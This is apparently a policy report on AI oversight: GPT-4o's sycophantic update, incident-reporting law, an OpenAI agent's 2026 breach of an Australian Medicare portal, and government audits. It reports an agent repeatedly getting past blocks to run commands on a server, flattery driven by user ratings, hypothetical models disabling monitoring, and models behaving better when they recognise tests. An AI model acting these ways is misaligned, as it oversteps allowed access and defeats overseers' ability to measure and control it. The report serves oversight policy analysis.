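OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company worried about the effects on users' mental health and emotional over-reliance.

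One of several changes in the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a simple example illustrates how this can happen. Imagine that a user describes a bad business plan and the model could give a candid answer or a flattering one:

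| | Main signal | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer scores 0.7 − 0.2w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. Training favors the flattering answer once w exceeds 20%, even though the main signal gives the candid answer a higher score and still has almost 80% of the weight at that point.

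Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behavior, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

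The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and also used such ratings among its measures in such trials. A model that has learned to win approval tends to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better.

Reviewing each change separately wouldn't have helped much either, because each had looked beneficial on its own. An inspector with full access to OpenAI's records might have approved them all.

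Government tests of the time were unlikely to have stopped the release. American and British testers mostly looked for dangerous capabilities and ways around guardrails, and OpenAI considered this a fairly subtle update to a model already on sale. China's content test counts endangering someone's mental or physical health as a risk, but only 20 of the 2,000 questions in the minimum bank cover it, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. A model that failed all ten would lose one percentage point, and it could lose ten percentage points and still pass.

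### A criterion that could have caught it

The criterion would have needed to apply to small updates. A sensible trigger would be any new reward signal based on users' behavior, even if the developer expects only minor effects.

It would also have needed a measure of sycophancy that didn't depend on whether users were pleased. Testers could write pairs of conversations that differ only in the opinion the user expresses. In one, the user loves a business plan, and in the other he doubts it. A model that judges the plan on its merits should reach roughly the same verdict both times. The result is then

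Flip rate = pairs in which the verdict follows the user's opinion ÷ all pairs

Suppose the old version flips in 10% of 200 pairs and the new one in 25%. A difference that large is very unlikely to be luck, and the developer should have to explain it before release. The flip rate would miss some of GPT-4o's worst behavior, which involved encouraging people who were angry or about to do something rash, so testers would also need conversations of that kind and people to grade the answers.

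OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, so a government would not have needed hindsight to require such a test. It could have used a more general rule that a developer must test for the behavior its own published principles prohibit and be willing to delay a release over the results. Officials would only have to check whether the developer had tested what it promised, not decide how friendly a chatbot should be, which is probably a good thing.

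The last requirement is that when expert testers have doubts the numbers don't support, someone must record those doubts and answer them in writing. The developer wouldn't have to act on every vague impression. But in April, OpenAI would have had to explain why a favorable trial with users outweighed its testers' unease, and someone might then have noticed that nobody had measured sycophancy.

OpenAI has since promised much of this voluntarily. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release even when it can't measure them perfectly, and give testers' impressions more weight. It also planned to let some users try certain models early and to announce even subtle updates.

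OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its plan to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead is less reassuring than its other plans. This would help with flattery that people soon tire of. But someone who has become emotionally dependent on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years, so a long-term rating could reward the over-reliance that OpenAI was worried about.

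China has since made rules for services where that danger is greatest. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that five government bodies issued them in April, and they took effect on 15 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a duty under Article 13 to identify risks to users promptly and respond to them. That duty concerns people already using the service, so it wouldn't by itself have made anyone examine a new reward signal before release.

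### Measuring the feedback loop

OpenAI acted quickly once the sycophantic version was in use. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first countermeasure came less than four days after the release began, and the reversal was complete after about five. A government that graded only speed would have rated OpenAI's response very highly.

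Speed is still worth measuring, since most reports concern faults that nobody caught before release. Three measures would cover most of the loop:

| Measure | Calculation | How a developer could flatter itself | Who collects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to response | Median time from a report to the first reply by someone who has looked into it | Count automatic replies | China in part: assessors compare handling records with the provider's own limit |
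| Time to repair | Median time from a report to a repair that users have received | Leave out reports it never repaired | No government publicly; China dropped its draft three-month limit |
| Recurrence | Repaired faults that come back in later tests ÷ repaired faults tested again | Test only the original wording | No government publicly |

M-26-04 neither requires nor recommends any of the three. The EU's code of practice suggests feedback channels but sets no time limit for ordinary complaints. Separate rules cover reporting serious incidents to governments.

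The second measure can change greatly depending on whether it includes unrepaired faults. Suppose a developer receives ten valid reports, repairs four of the faults in three days each and leaves six open for more than 90 days. The median for the repaired faults is three days, but the median for all ten is over 90. Developers should also give separate figures for each level of severity, because many quick fixes to trivial faults will otherwise hide a universal jailbreak that stayed open for months.

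Recurrence is the hardest of the three to measure and probably the most informative. Testers need many attempts to show that a repair works. If a repaired classifier blocks a technique 20 times out of 20, the technique's true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts its figure of over 99% for Amazon's technique is based on, and a government should ask.

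Testers also need to repeat the test on later versions. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o with the older version, but users' ratings would still favor agreeable answers the next time OpenAI trained a model on them. A low flip rate on the restored version would be little evidence of how the next update will behave.

A government can use these measures without reading individual complaints or learning how a jailbreak works. A developer that logs its reports properly already has the dates for the first two measures, and it could publish the medians without breaking any confidentiality agreement with the people who submitted the reports.

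## Incident reports, repairs and re-testing after release

User complaints and bug-bounty reports normally go to the developer, which decides whether to share them. The EU, California and New York have written rules that require developers to report the worst failures, but the rules differ considerably on which failures those are.

### Incidents, near misses and known jailbreaks

A reportable incident is an event that a developer has to tell a government about. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and serious cybersecurity breaches. These count even if the model contributed only indirectly.

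California's list is much narrower. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- Someone gets into, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
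- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

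The code's glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't (Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text). The code doesn't require a separate report for each near miss, but a developer reporting a serious incident must include any connected pattern of near misses that its monitoring has found.

A known jailbreak is a weakness rather than an event. Someone has shown that it works, but perhaps nobody has used it to cause harm.

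Here is how the definitions would probably sort four invented cases:

| Case | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher publishes a universal jailbreak for nerve-agent recipes, and nobody is known to have used it | No incident report; arguably a near miss | No report |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | No report |
| A chatbot's advice leads to one user's death | Report within 10 days | Probably no report |
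| A model secretly disables its developer's monitoring during ordinary work, and no harm follows | Probably a near miss | Report within 15 days, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The bypass of Fable 5 in June resembles the first case, since no victim is known. California law therefore probably didn't require Anthropic to report the failure, though the US government suspended the model over it.

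A narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable, but California's treatment of stolen weights is hard to defend. A thief can run the model without its classifiers or account checks, and the first injury may come months later, when a report is too late to serve as a warning.

By contrast, three of the four reporting triggers in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, require no harm, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. These three are unauthorized access to weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control. The post's author, who isn't a lawyer, thinks that any model that breaks out of its test environment would require a federal report within 72 hours. The author also considers a perfectly secure networked environment essentially impossible, so there could be a lot of reports. Many would concern trivial escapes, but officials would learn about a weakness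 before it injured someone.

### The three duties compared

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident in which the model was involved, directly or indirectly | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
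| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
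| In force | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The deadlines in days in the EU column come only from the code, which is voluntary. The AI Act itself requires reports "without undue delay", so a company that hasn't signed the code would have to show that it reported promptly enough. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law and private parties cannot sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

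When a reporting deadline starts to run can matter as much as its length. In the EU, it starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. Descriptions of New York's rule differ. *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026), from January, calls it a "reasonable belief" standard. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), written after the final amendment in March, describes a deadline that runs from "a determination" that an incident occurred. If a developer can wait for its own formal determination, the 72 hours might begin weeks after an engineer first suspected an incident.

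The EU also asks for much more information. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the duty is to report what is known, so a developer records any gaps in its knowledge. While the incident is unresolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must analyse the root cause, including any guardrails that failed or were bypassed. These reports give the AI Office decent evidence of how the developer diagnosed and repaired the problem, but the code doesn't tell developers to repeat the original attack on the repaired system and report how often it still works.

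California's reporting form requires only four items, none of which covers repairs: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The state can share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised yearly summary, according to the provisions Counsel Stack reproduces. New York's yearly reports start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Outsiders are unlikely to learn from either state's yearly reports whether a particular fault was fixed.

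California also has to decide which reports to prioritize. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) count this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

All three reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows. A company that never searches its logs will find few incidents to report, while a careful competitor will look accident-prone. The code's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing is meant to soften this effect. Reporting requirements still work much better when developers are also required to look for incidents.

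### The EU's duty to monitor released models

The EU code requires post-market monitoring. From a model's release until its retirement, the developer must gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has, to check whether the risks it accepted at release are still acceptable.

The code gives 11 examples of methods. Besides complaint channels and bug bounties, they include watching malware collections and online forums for signs of misuse, analysing logs while protecting users' privacy, and recording breaches of the usage rules. A developer can also monitor the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. The developer must consider these examples but doesn't have to use any particular one. If it sells its own products built on the model, it must monitor the model in those products too.

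The most demanding requirement is that a developer give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest guardrails. Evaluators could then test both capabilities and guardrails on the same model. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not misusing customers' data. It generally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, which is far less restrictive than the confidentiality terms of Anthropic's bug bounty. A developer doesn't have to provide this access for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an established reference model.

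The duty has two important gaps. The code doesn't specify how often a developer must search its logs or how quickly it should notice a problem. Post-market monitoring also starts at release, although an agent can do damage during training or testing.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

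Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of official emails and texts, which the government tabled in parliament in November, to build a timeline of much of what followed. The agent lacked the usual guardrails of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

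The portal holds aggregated figures, not individual medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, as Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | |
| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | By 12 August | 55 |
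| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 29 |
| Agency staff read the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The agency confirms the flaw, tells the country's cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |
| The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 19 September | 4 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

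The feedback loop first failed at detection, which took 55 of the 84 days before the email. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face security incident in July, which also involved its agents. Services Australia's own systems hadn't detected the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look at why.

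OpenAI then waited another 29 days before reporting what it knew. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Meanwhile, anyone else could have found and used the same flaw. If OpenAI had sent its email on 12 August and the agency had responded at the same pace, the portal would have gone offline around 17 August, about four weeks earlier than it did.

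Some time was also lost because OpenAI emailed its report of the breach to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman didn't mention the breach.

The Australian side was also slow to pass the news upwards, perhaps because the agency rated the incident "low" in impact. That rating was reasonable if the agency considered only the data, but it overlooked the behaviour that alarmed Albanese, who said the agent had met repeated blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". An agent that behaves this way on a statistics portal could do the same on a system holding patient records.

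Would any of the reporting duties have changed these dates? Suppose that the clock started on 12 August, the latest date by which OpenAI had recorded the breach:

| Rule | Would it have required a report? | Deadline | Who would have heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | AI Office in Brussels |
| SB 53 | Probably not, since nobody was hurt | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
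| RAISE Act | No: not yet in force, and a similar definition | 15 August | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Possibly, as loss of control | 15 August | US federal government |

Of the existing rules, the EU code comes closest to requiring OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI has signed it, and its incident duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release. Wanting to finish investigating would have been a poor excuse for delaying the report, because the first report can have gaps. But OpenAI could have argued that a breach exposing program files and aggregated statistics wasn't "serious", or that the code didn't cover this version of the model because it wasn't on the European market.

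Even a timely report would have gone to Brussels, and the code doesn't require the AI Office to warn Australia. None of the three existing rules requires a developer to tell a system's owner when the developer's agent has entered it. Such a duty would have helped Services Australia more than a shorter deadline for reports to regulators. It could simply require the developer to tell the owner's security team within a few days of the first credible evidence and send the full analysis later.

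OpenAI has since adopted time limits of its own. In September, press reports said it would disclose incidents publicly within six business days if they were ready, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Under the 12-day limit, counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have disclosed the breach by 28 August. The Australian government might not have welcomed that, since the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

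Australia's government plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told reporters that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against breaking into computers. Those laws could punish a breach, but they wouldn't necessarily require developers to report it.

### Changes that make an evaluation stale

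Once a developer has repaired a fault, its earlier test results may no longer describe the system people are using. The same is true after many ordinary product changes:

| Change | What may be out of date | EU code: fresh assessment? | SB 53 and RAISE Act: new public report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Jailbreak resistance and over-refusal; probably not the bare model's capability | If it materially weakens the case that the risks are acceptable | If the developer counts it as a substantial modification |
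| Further training | Capability, refusals and general behavior | If the model changes materially | As above |
| New tools, such as web search | What the model can do, and how an outsider could hijack it | If the model's abilities or options change materially | As above |
| Wider access | Assumptions about who will attack the system and how often | If the model's use changes materially | Probably not, because the model is the same |
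| A serious incident or near miss, with no change to the model | Confidence in the earlier tests | If it materially weakens the case that the risks are acceptable | No |

Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 made the earlier over-refusal figures obsolete but probably provided no new information about the model's hacking ability. A tester could have repeated only the guardrail tests and kept the other results.

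The EU has the strongest re-testing rule. A developer justifies each release in a report to the AI Office, and must update that report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The update involves a full risk assessment, though the developer can reuse any parts that still hold. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing the change. For other causes, such as an incident, it has a "reasonable" time to finish. Developers must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, including for models that haven't changed.

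California and New York require disclosure, which is a weaker duty. A developer releasing a substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report, and a large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. Each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides what counts as "substantially modified", so it could set a high threshold and make many small changes without reaching it.

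Elsewhere, the duty to re-test is weaker or only proposed. UK AISI has named events that should prompt new tests but can't compel them, and China's content standard lets the provider decide which updates are important enough to require re-testing. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill in the US Congress would send a covered model back to the NSA after any substantial modification.

Words like "material" and "substantial" are hard to apply in practice, because a developer may have to test a change to find out whether it was material. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was fairly subtle, so it would probably have seen no need for a full assessment. The code partly addresses this with "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which developers run at trigger points they choose themselves. It would be sensible for developers to run a fixed set of quick tests after every change,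 and a full evaluation whenever the results shift.

The cheap tests still need to be large enough to detect a change in the failure rate. Suppose a model wrongly answers 2% of harmful requests before an update and 4% afterwards. A test of 300 requests would find 6 failures before and 12 after, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time even if the update had changed nothing. With 1,000 requests, the counts would be 20 and 40, and a gap that large would appear by chance only about 1% of the time. A developer using the smaller test could double its model's failure rate and reasonably report no clear change.

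### Testing and guidance from CAISI and NIST

CAISI's agreements with the large American developers allow for testing after release, but most of what is publicly known about this work concerns individual products. Its staff found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent after it went on sale, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI has also assessed Chinese models after their release, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. These spot checks are useful but fall far short of continuous monitoring. CAISI is not known to re-test American models on a fixed schedule, and since it has stopped publishing its research, outsiders can't tell whether it does so privately.

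CAISI isn't known to run a mandatory incident-reporting channel for developers. Anthropic promised in June to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, but that commitment is voluntary and covers only one company. Under SB 53, California can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

NIST's general guidance on monitoring is also voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to monitor AI systems in use, plan how to respond to incidents, take in reports from users and tell affected communities about errors. A 2024 profile for generative AI gives more detailed suggestions on disclosing incidents. An organisation that followed this advice would have a process for handling an incident like the Medicare breach. But the framework is meant for organisations of every kind, so it sets no deadline for reporting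 incidents to a government and no test that a repaired guardrail has to pass.

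## How governments verify what developers claim

Governments get most of their evidence about guardrails from developers' own accounts, such as incident reports. California's SB 53 accepts this as a starting point. Singer and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, because they have much of the expertise, and public bodies then check the claims. The checking is less developed, and Singer and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its means of evaluating models.

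### Six kinds of evidence for one claim

Suppose a developer tells officials that its new model's guardrails block help with cyberattacks. The officials could use six kinds of evidence, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What officials would check | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's statement | Which product, users and kinds of help it covers | All of it, even if the developer sincerely believes it |
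| Documents and test logs | The attacks, the number of attempts, the grading, the version and the date | The developer may have missed an attack or left out some runs |
| A government test through the ordinary interface | Whether officials' own attacks get through the product on sale | Attacks that the officials didn't try may work |
| A test with access to classifiers and staff | How much each layer blocks by itself, and where the engineers expect trouble | The public may get a different version |
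| An independent audit | Whether the developer followed its rules for testing, approving and repairing guardrails | The rules may be poor, so the guardrails fail anyway |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Changes, failures and internal disagreements as they happen | The company may keep things from them, or win them over |

A developer's statement is too vague to check if it could be true of one product and false of another. GPT-6 Astra, for example, completes far more requests for exploits under its looser setting for approved users than with its normal guardrails. Officials should therefore first get the developer to state which product and setting its claim covers, so that they can test it.

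Developers' claims are more credible when false statements carry penalties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May draft of a law that the state has since enacted, prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the commission to demand testimony from executives and documents from companies. These penalties discourage lying, but an honest developer can still be wrong about its guardrails.

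Officials who have the test logs can check how the developer graded the results. Suppose the logs cover 10,000 attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and the developer's graders marked 100 of them as successful, a rate of 1%. An official draws 200 of the "blocked" attempts at random and finds that six contain working exploit code. If the other blocked attempts are similar, the graders missed about 300 successes, and the true rate is around 4%. This check takes one person a few days, but it can't uncover an attack that nobody at the company thought of.

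In a test through the ordinary interface, officials don't have to rely on the developer's records at all. One successful attack is enough to disprove a claim that the guardrails always work. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, since somebody else might have succeeded. Officials also can't tell which layer stopped them, and that can matter a great deal. Imagine two products:

- In the first, refusal training lets 60% of malicious requests through, and the classifier stops 99% of those.
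- In the second, refusal training and the classifier each let through 8%, and they fail independently.

The two products look the same through the ordinary interface, because about 0.6% of malicious requests get through each. But if an attacker finds a cipher the classifier can't read, 60% of their requests will get through the first product and only 8% through the second. Testers who can switch off the classifier would see the difference in an hour. They could also ask the engineers which attacks they are most worried about. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised government partners this kind of early access to its guardrails.

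Auditors usually examine the company's conduct rather than the model. For the cyberattack claim, they would look for a written rule on what the classifier must block, a test before release, approval from someone with the power to delay the release, and records of fixes. A company could have all of these and still sell a chatbot that an amateur can jailbreak. An audit of procedures is therefore often weaker evidence about today's guardrails than a few days of attacks, but it is better evidence about whether the next model will be tested properly.

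An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months or years, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at nuclear power plants. The evaluator could monitor the guardrails from week to week, and might hear doubts that are never included in a written report. In April 2025, an evaluator at OpenAI could have asked why the company was releasing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its expert testers' unease about it.

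The government may still learn nothing from her unless she can report without the developer's permission. OpenAI waited 29 days before telling Australia that its agent had breached the Medicare portal. She could have prevented most of that delay if she had been free to report the breach, but might have prevented none of it if she had needed OpenAI's permission. OpenAI was also slow to detect the breach, and she probably would have helped less with that unless she had been searching old training runs herself.

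A handful of embedded evaluators can't follow every change at a company with thousands of employees, and after working beside the engineers for a year, they may find it hard to write a damning report about them. A government that wants embedded evaluators should pay them itself, move them between companies and let them report without the developer's approval.

### How a good result can mislead

The first threat to a test is lack of time. Suppose that testers would need 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, with the same chance of success in every hour. The chance that they find nothing in T hours is then

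P(nothing found) = e^(−T/100)

After 40 hours, testers would still have a 67% chance of finding no jailbreak in a system that they could break in a few weeks. They would need to test for 300 hours to bring that chance down to 5%. Two people working full time could do that within the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, so for a single kind of harm, the number of testers may matter more than the number of days. But they would have no time left to test for other harms, and they would have to start again if the developer replaced its classifier in the third week.

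The developer may also release a different version from the one the government tested, even without intending to deceive, for example by making a last-minute fix. Officials can record a digital fingerprint of the weights and settings during the test and ask the developer for the fingerprint of the released version, but they must trust the developer to report it truthfully. Repeating part of the test on the public product is a more independent check. If 10 of 500 malicious requests got through the tested version and 30 of the same 500 get through the public one, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a thousand.

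Officials should run this second test from accounts that the developer can't link to the government, as the Government Accountability Office's investigators did. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because the company had programmed them to recognise the tests and run more cleanly during them. A developer could similarly apply a stricter classifier to an account it knows belongs to the government.

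A model may recognise a test without anyone having planned it. In the worst case, it always refuses malicious requests when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would with a real user. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

True failure rate = measured failure rate ÷ (1 − a)

If a model fails 2% of its tests but recognises half of them and passes all of those, its true failure rate is 4%, which is worse but perhaps still tolerable. If it recognises 90%, the true rate is 20%. The share of tests a model recognises is hard to measure. Apollo Research counted how often Astra mentioned a possible evaluation, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

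This threat is probably smaller for the cyberattack claim than for claims about how an agent behaves when nobody is watching, because classifiers do much of the blocking and a simple classifier doesn't reason about who is asking. A classifier can still score unusually well on a test if the developer trained it on similar questions. Testers can reduce both problems by using private questions that resemble real users' requests.

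The last threat is harder to measure. An evaluator who depends on the developer for access has a reason to avoid offending it. UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers, so a company that disliked its findings could offer less access next time. Private evaluators are in a weaker position because the developer may also be their customer. Even if their fee for this year's work is guaranteed, a harsh report could lose them next year's contract.

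Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them move between evaluators and developers. Singer and colleagues disclose that one co-author now works at Anthropic, another at the California office that receives incident reports, and one adviser at OpenAI. A specialist who hopes to work for a developer one day may hesitate to criticise it in public, though such moves don't show that anyone's work was biased.

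### What the audit rules cover

Several governments now have rules or agreements that bring in outsiders to check a developer's claims. They differ widely in how much those outsiders would learn about guardrails or feedback:

| Regime | Must developers take part? | Guardrails | Feedback | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if they are large | Through the developer's own rules on catastrophic risk | A contact channel and a process for serious incidents | 2028 |
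| California SB 813 | No | If the verifier chooses to test them | Not mentioned | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | Only as controls needed to comply with state law | Not mentioned | 2029 |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if they have signed, with exceptions | Yes | Under a separate duty to monitor released models | In force |
| White House Accord | No, it is voluntary | Not by name | A promise to fix problems, but no channel for users | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |

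Only the EU code clearly has outsiders test the model and its guardrails. The others are mostly about procedures.

### Illinois' compulsory audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It is the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose how they manage risks but do not require audits.

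From 2028, Illinois's AI safety law requires a company to hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must assess whether the company substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for that purpose. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report. A company that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

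The Act requires each large developer to publish a framework for reducing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows it. If a developer promises a guardrail in its framework, such as a classifier for nerve-agent recipes, the auditor can check that the developer built and tested it. But the Act sets no standard for how well the classifier must work.

The audit could leave the cyberattack claim almost entirely unchecked. The Act uses the same standard for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, so it covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. It probably doesn't cover an attack that a person launches using exploit code from a chatbot. Even an autonomous attack counts only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Act does cover expert-level help to a person with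 a weapon of mass destruction, but the same threshold applies.

Under the May draft, whose details later amendments may have changed, the developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. For security, the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The draft doesn't mention access to the model or its classifiers, so an auditor could read the results of a jailbreak test but would have no clear right to run one. The developer can also redact the state's copy of the report, but must explain in general terms what it removed and why.

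To protect the auditor's independence, the draft bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the findings. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year. Illinois could fix this fairly cheaply by assigning auditors itself and paying them through a fee on large developers, similar to the one the Act already lets the state charge for its own administrative costs.

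Critics of the bill questioned who could be an auditor. In committee on 13 May, the state senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from being one, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The draft filed on 19 May addressed this by requiring demonstrated competence, including experience with specialists in frontier-model safety. The next day, a representative of the industry group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

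TechNet's concern about subjectivity is reasonable, although it applies more to the audit Illinois could have required than to the one it did. Judging whether a company's guardrails are good enough is much more subjective than checking whether it published its framework, but also more useful. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Cooley expects audits to verify that risk measures work. If audits do this, auditors will need a way to justify their judgments, such as attacking each guardrail for a stated number of hours.

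Developers may prefer a narrower audit. The law firm Cooley warns them that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in a lawsuit, and advises them to consider which parts of the process legal privilege might protect. This is ordinary legal advice, but a company that follows it may write down less about its guardrails' weaknesses.

### California's voluntary verifiers

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire them. The first, SB 813, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028, after consulting working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the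 arrangement a voluntary, flexible framework.

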